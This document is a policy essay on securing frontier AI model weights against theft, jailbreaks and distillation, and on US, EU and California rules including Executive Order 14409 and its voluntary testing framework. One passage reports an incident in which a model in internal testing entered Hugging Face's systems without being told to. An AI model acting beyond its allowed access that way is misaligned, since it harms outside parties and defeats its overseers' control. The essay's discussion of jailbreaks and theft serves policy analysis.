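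A common argument is that security doesn't have to be perfect if it makes theft slow and expensive. It is stronger for AI models than for most secrets because models lose their value so quickly. If setting up a stolen model takes a month, AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking implies that a theft completed more than six months after release gives no advantage over a free download. Under a cap of 5% a year, even the smallest useful copy in the table would take two and a half years to steal. Under a cap of one gigabyte an hour, it would take five days, which is almost no protection.

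Delay also gives the defender time to notice the theft, but only if someone is looking. Advanced intruders often go unnoticed for far longer than 42 or even 200 days, which is a good reason to combine caps with checks like those of Rinberg and colleagues, which force a thief to move slowly or be caught.

Making model weights harder to steal can also deter some states from trying. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 ordinary operations a year but run top-priority ones infrequently. A company that reached SL4 would force a foreign service to use one of those rare operations to steal a model, when it could use it to steal a rival's military plans. Some states would still try. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train such a model may be willing to pay more to steal one than the model cost to build.

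These delays assume that the thief has to use the slow route. A cap that delays a hacker by two years doesn't delay an employee with a memory card, so the actual delay depends on the easiest route left open. A company can close most of those routes for an unreleased model, because only its own staff need to use it. When a model is on sale to the public, its weights sit on thousands of servers, and researchers have so far tested the best available protection only on much smaller models.

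## What governments ask of developers

A company that considers only how theft would hurt its own competitive lead will invest less in security than the public needs. Governments can try to close that gap by persuading or compelling developers, and the United States has mostly tried persuasion. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before giving them to any other outsider. The European Union and California have passed laws that bind developers. The United States also wrote an export rule for model weights in January 2025, but withdrew it before anyone had to comply.

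### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

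The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work for the Pentagon in secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers.

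The benchmark measures what a model can do, which is a sensible way to pick the models that matter, but it doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards hold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they should score alike on a pure test of ability, even though an attacker would have to jailbreak only one of them. The benchmark doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. They would presumably include companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the early access to repair their systems, much as Project Glasswing's members do. An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP. AISI needed hours to break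 Fable 5 for single exchanges and days for longer tasks, so 30 days is probably enough to find a serious jailbreak, but it may not be enough to fix it as well.

The order also created a clearinghouse to prevent duplicate scans for software flaws across organisations, confirm the flaws found and decide which repairs are most urgent. This is the only part of the order that still helps after a model is jailbroken or stolen, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model found it.

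The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could suspend Fable 5 under export rules ten days later without contradicting the order. The suspension changed what "voluntary" meant to developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new model GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. It may have agreed that this was prudent, but it had also just seen a company that argued have its model suspended.

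### What the administration has done since

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration did not explain how it would protect the sensitive data it collects. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

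The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but then declined to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the fact that the documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials presented the final document at a meeting in early August and did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so people in the industry have been working from memory.

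Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says that the framework excludes models that anyone can download, and that officials encouraged companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible. Axios found that the framework has no clear definition of a covered model, which one source summed up as "you know what I mean", and no process for reporting incidents publicly.

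Tucker (2026), writing in Defense One, describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts and reports lawmakers' complaint that policy was "ad-hoc". Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, made that complaint at length in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability, which laws they relied on, and how a company could appeal.

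The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension, but this is weak evidence because investors may have had other reasons to buy. The argument is still reasonable, since a hospital choosing a model cares whether it will still work next month.

Two days later the Republican senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury for more oversight. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) mentions a July incident in which an OpenAI model, without being told to, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was still in internal testing. A review that begins a few weeks before release would come too late to prevent an incident like that or to protect an unreleased model from spies.

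The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and asks for the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

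A less sinister explanation, from a Semafor columnist, is that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody has worked out how to test these models properly. That may well be true, and it would justify leaving the framework unfinished, but not keeping it secret. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them, but nobody gains a similar advantage from knowing which models need testing or where to appeal.

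The government also has too few people to do the testing. In May, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House then told the centre to delete the announcement and stop talking to the public, KEYT reports, and some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA instead. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CISA is short of people too, having lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

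### Europe, California and the withdrawn export rule

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds both companies.

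Under that chapter, a company must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to the aim of RAND's SL3. The company must also consider other attackers it can expect. A developer with a very capable model could hardly ignore foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not require it to be able to stop them. Anthropic's admission that skilled insiders were "out of scope" for its protections is in tension with the requirement to cover insiders, although how much protection the Code requires is open to argument.

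California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft or tampering. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company would comply if it promised modest security and delivered it, but might not if it promised SL4 and fell short. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest.

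The American export rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. It also set security conditions for large approved data centres abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

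| | Executive Order 14409 | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | Withdrawn export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody; developers choose whether to join | Signatories; the AI Act binds other developers of the same class of model | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Exporters of closed weights that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train |
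| What they must protect | The model, while the government has access to it | Weights, the computers that hold them, and safeguards | Unreleased weights, in whatever way the developer has published | Weights, from reaching unapproved recipients |
| Who checks | The NSA, for hacking ability only | The Commission's AI Office, with some outside evaluation | No auditor; the state's attorney general can sue | The Commerce Department, through licences |
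| What happens on failure | Nothing under the order itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil or criminal export penalties |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to 3% of it, or $300 million, which would pay several times over for the 100 security specialists RAND recommends at SL4. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the cost of a frontier training run. But the Commission could not fine developers for breaking these duties until August 2026, so the larger penalty has had little time to influence them.

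Both the EU Code and the export rule made an exception for closed models that are less capable than the best open-weight model. This is good design because it ends the duty to guard a model at about the time when stealing it would give a thief nothing more than a free download would.

### Jailbreaks, theft and distillation

The EU Code is the only one of the four that names jailbreaking. Its signatories must make their safeguards withstand hostile pressure, including jailbreaking, in proportion to the risk. SB 53 covers the subject indirectly by requiring developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risk and to test whether their measures work. Executive Order 14409 gives government testers time to find a jailbreak but does not require the developer to fix it. The export rule would not have affected GTG-1002, which never needed a copy of Claude's weights.

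The Code is also the strongest on theft. Besides the security goal, it asks companies to report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days. California's law also requires reports, but it counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company might therefore have no duty to tell the state even if it knew that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it to read a ministry's email.

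The export rule's licensing requirement would not have stopped thieves directly, but it could have reduced the number of foreign data centres with copies to steal. The executive order sets no standard for how developers store weights. A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directs the Pentagon, the NSA and others to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, for example with joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies can decline this help, but it could be more useful than a rule, because RAND doubted that any company could reach SL5 without it.

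None of the four deals directly with distillation. A developer could comply with every rule in the table while a reseller in Singapore collected millions of its model's answers.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has started to work on that gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main distillation bill, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, in April 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, might settle whether the government can restrict access to a hosted model, but it would not make model weights harder to steal. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

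After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office says it would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. Officials would then have a law written for the purpose instead of having to stretch the export rules, as they arguably did in June. A shutdown order would work against a jailbreak because the company controls the service, but it would not stop anyone from running a stolen copy.

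The most urgent deadline in December is the 11th, when the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire. The law protects companies from certain lawsuits when they exchange information about attacks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and others want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. If the protections lapsed, companies could still report flaws, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it.

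Reporting attacks is still mostly voluntary. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an American task force met on 12 November to discuss standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

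The best argument for binding rules is that a stolen model mostly harms people other than its developer. Under voluntary schemes, a developer that slows its research to guard its weights, or blocks more requests to stop jailbreaks, is also at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

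Binding rules can also protect the companies. Anthropic asked for a fair process set out in law, and the five senators wanted much the same. Developers seem to gain little from the present arrangement being voluntary. A developer has no published standard to meet and no appeal if officials decide it has failed, yet it can lose its market in 90 minutes.

However, laws go out of date quickly. A threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations may miss a dangerous model whose makers used better methods, or cover a harmless one a few years later. Regulators also need staff who can judge what developers tell them, and the American agencies have been losing such staff. Companies may be more open with a body that can't punish them. AISI has no regulatory power, and OpenAI and Anthropic let it attack their models and fixed the weaknesses it found. American or European rules would not reach a Chinese developer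 that publishes its model's weights online, although the EU can restrict the model's sale in Europe.

These objections apply much more to jailbreaks than to theft. Nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak, and the best defences change within months, so a detailed legal standard would soon be impossible to meet or out of date. A duty to repair serious failures quickly would stay useful for longer. Weight security changes more slowly. Keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can reach them and capping how much data research servers send out were good advice in 2024 and still are, and an inspector can check all three. A binding minimum standard for weight security, with a duty to report thefts whether or not anyone dies, would therefore be easier to defend than a binding standard for safeguards against jailbreaks.

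### Early access as another target

Testing models before release also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and information about cyberattacks could attract hackers. The government's record gives reason for concern. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. Other attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

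The risk depends on what "access" means, which the order does not specify. If testers send prompts to a model on the developer's own servers, as customers do, the weights stay there. A spy in the testers' office could misuse the model or copy its answers, but could not steal the weights. If the government wants the weights on its own network, it creates another copy just before release, when a stolen model is worth most.

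Running the classified benchmark on a company's servers would reveal the questions to the company, which gives the NSA a reason to prefer the second arrangement and run the model on its own systems. One compromise would be an isolated room at the developer's site where staff with security clearances run the tests and only the results leave, but few developers have such a room today.

The risk of losing a model also grows with the time a government stores it. As a hypothetical example, if a government network had a 10% chance per year of losing whatever it held, a model stored there for 30 days would face a risk of about 0.9%. If the government tested ten models a year, one after another, the chance of losing at least one would be about 8%. Officials advise developers to share models close to release, which may shorten this exposure but leaves less time to fix the problems testers find.

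Trusted partners multiply the problem because each brings its own employees and contractors. The forum group that used Mythos Preview got in partly through a contractor's access, without attacking Anthropic's core systems. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework should set rules on cybersecurity and insider risk for the government's own access, but that it was unclear who the partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing partners. Those criteria could include a minimum level of security, so that companies with weak security would not get early access to a frontier model.
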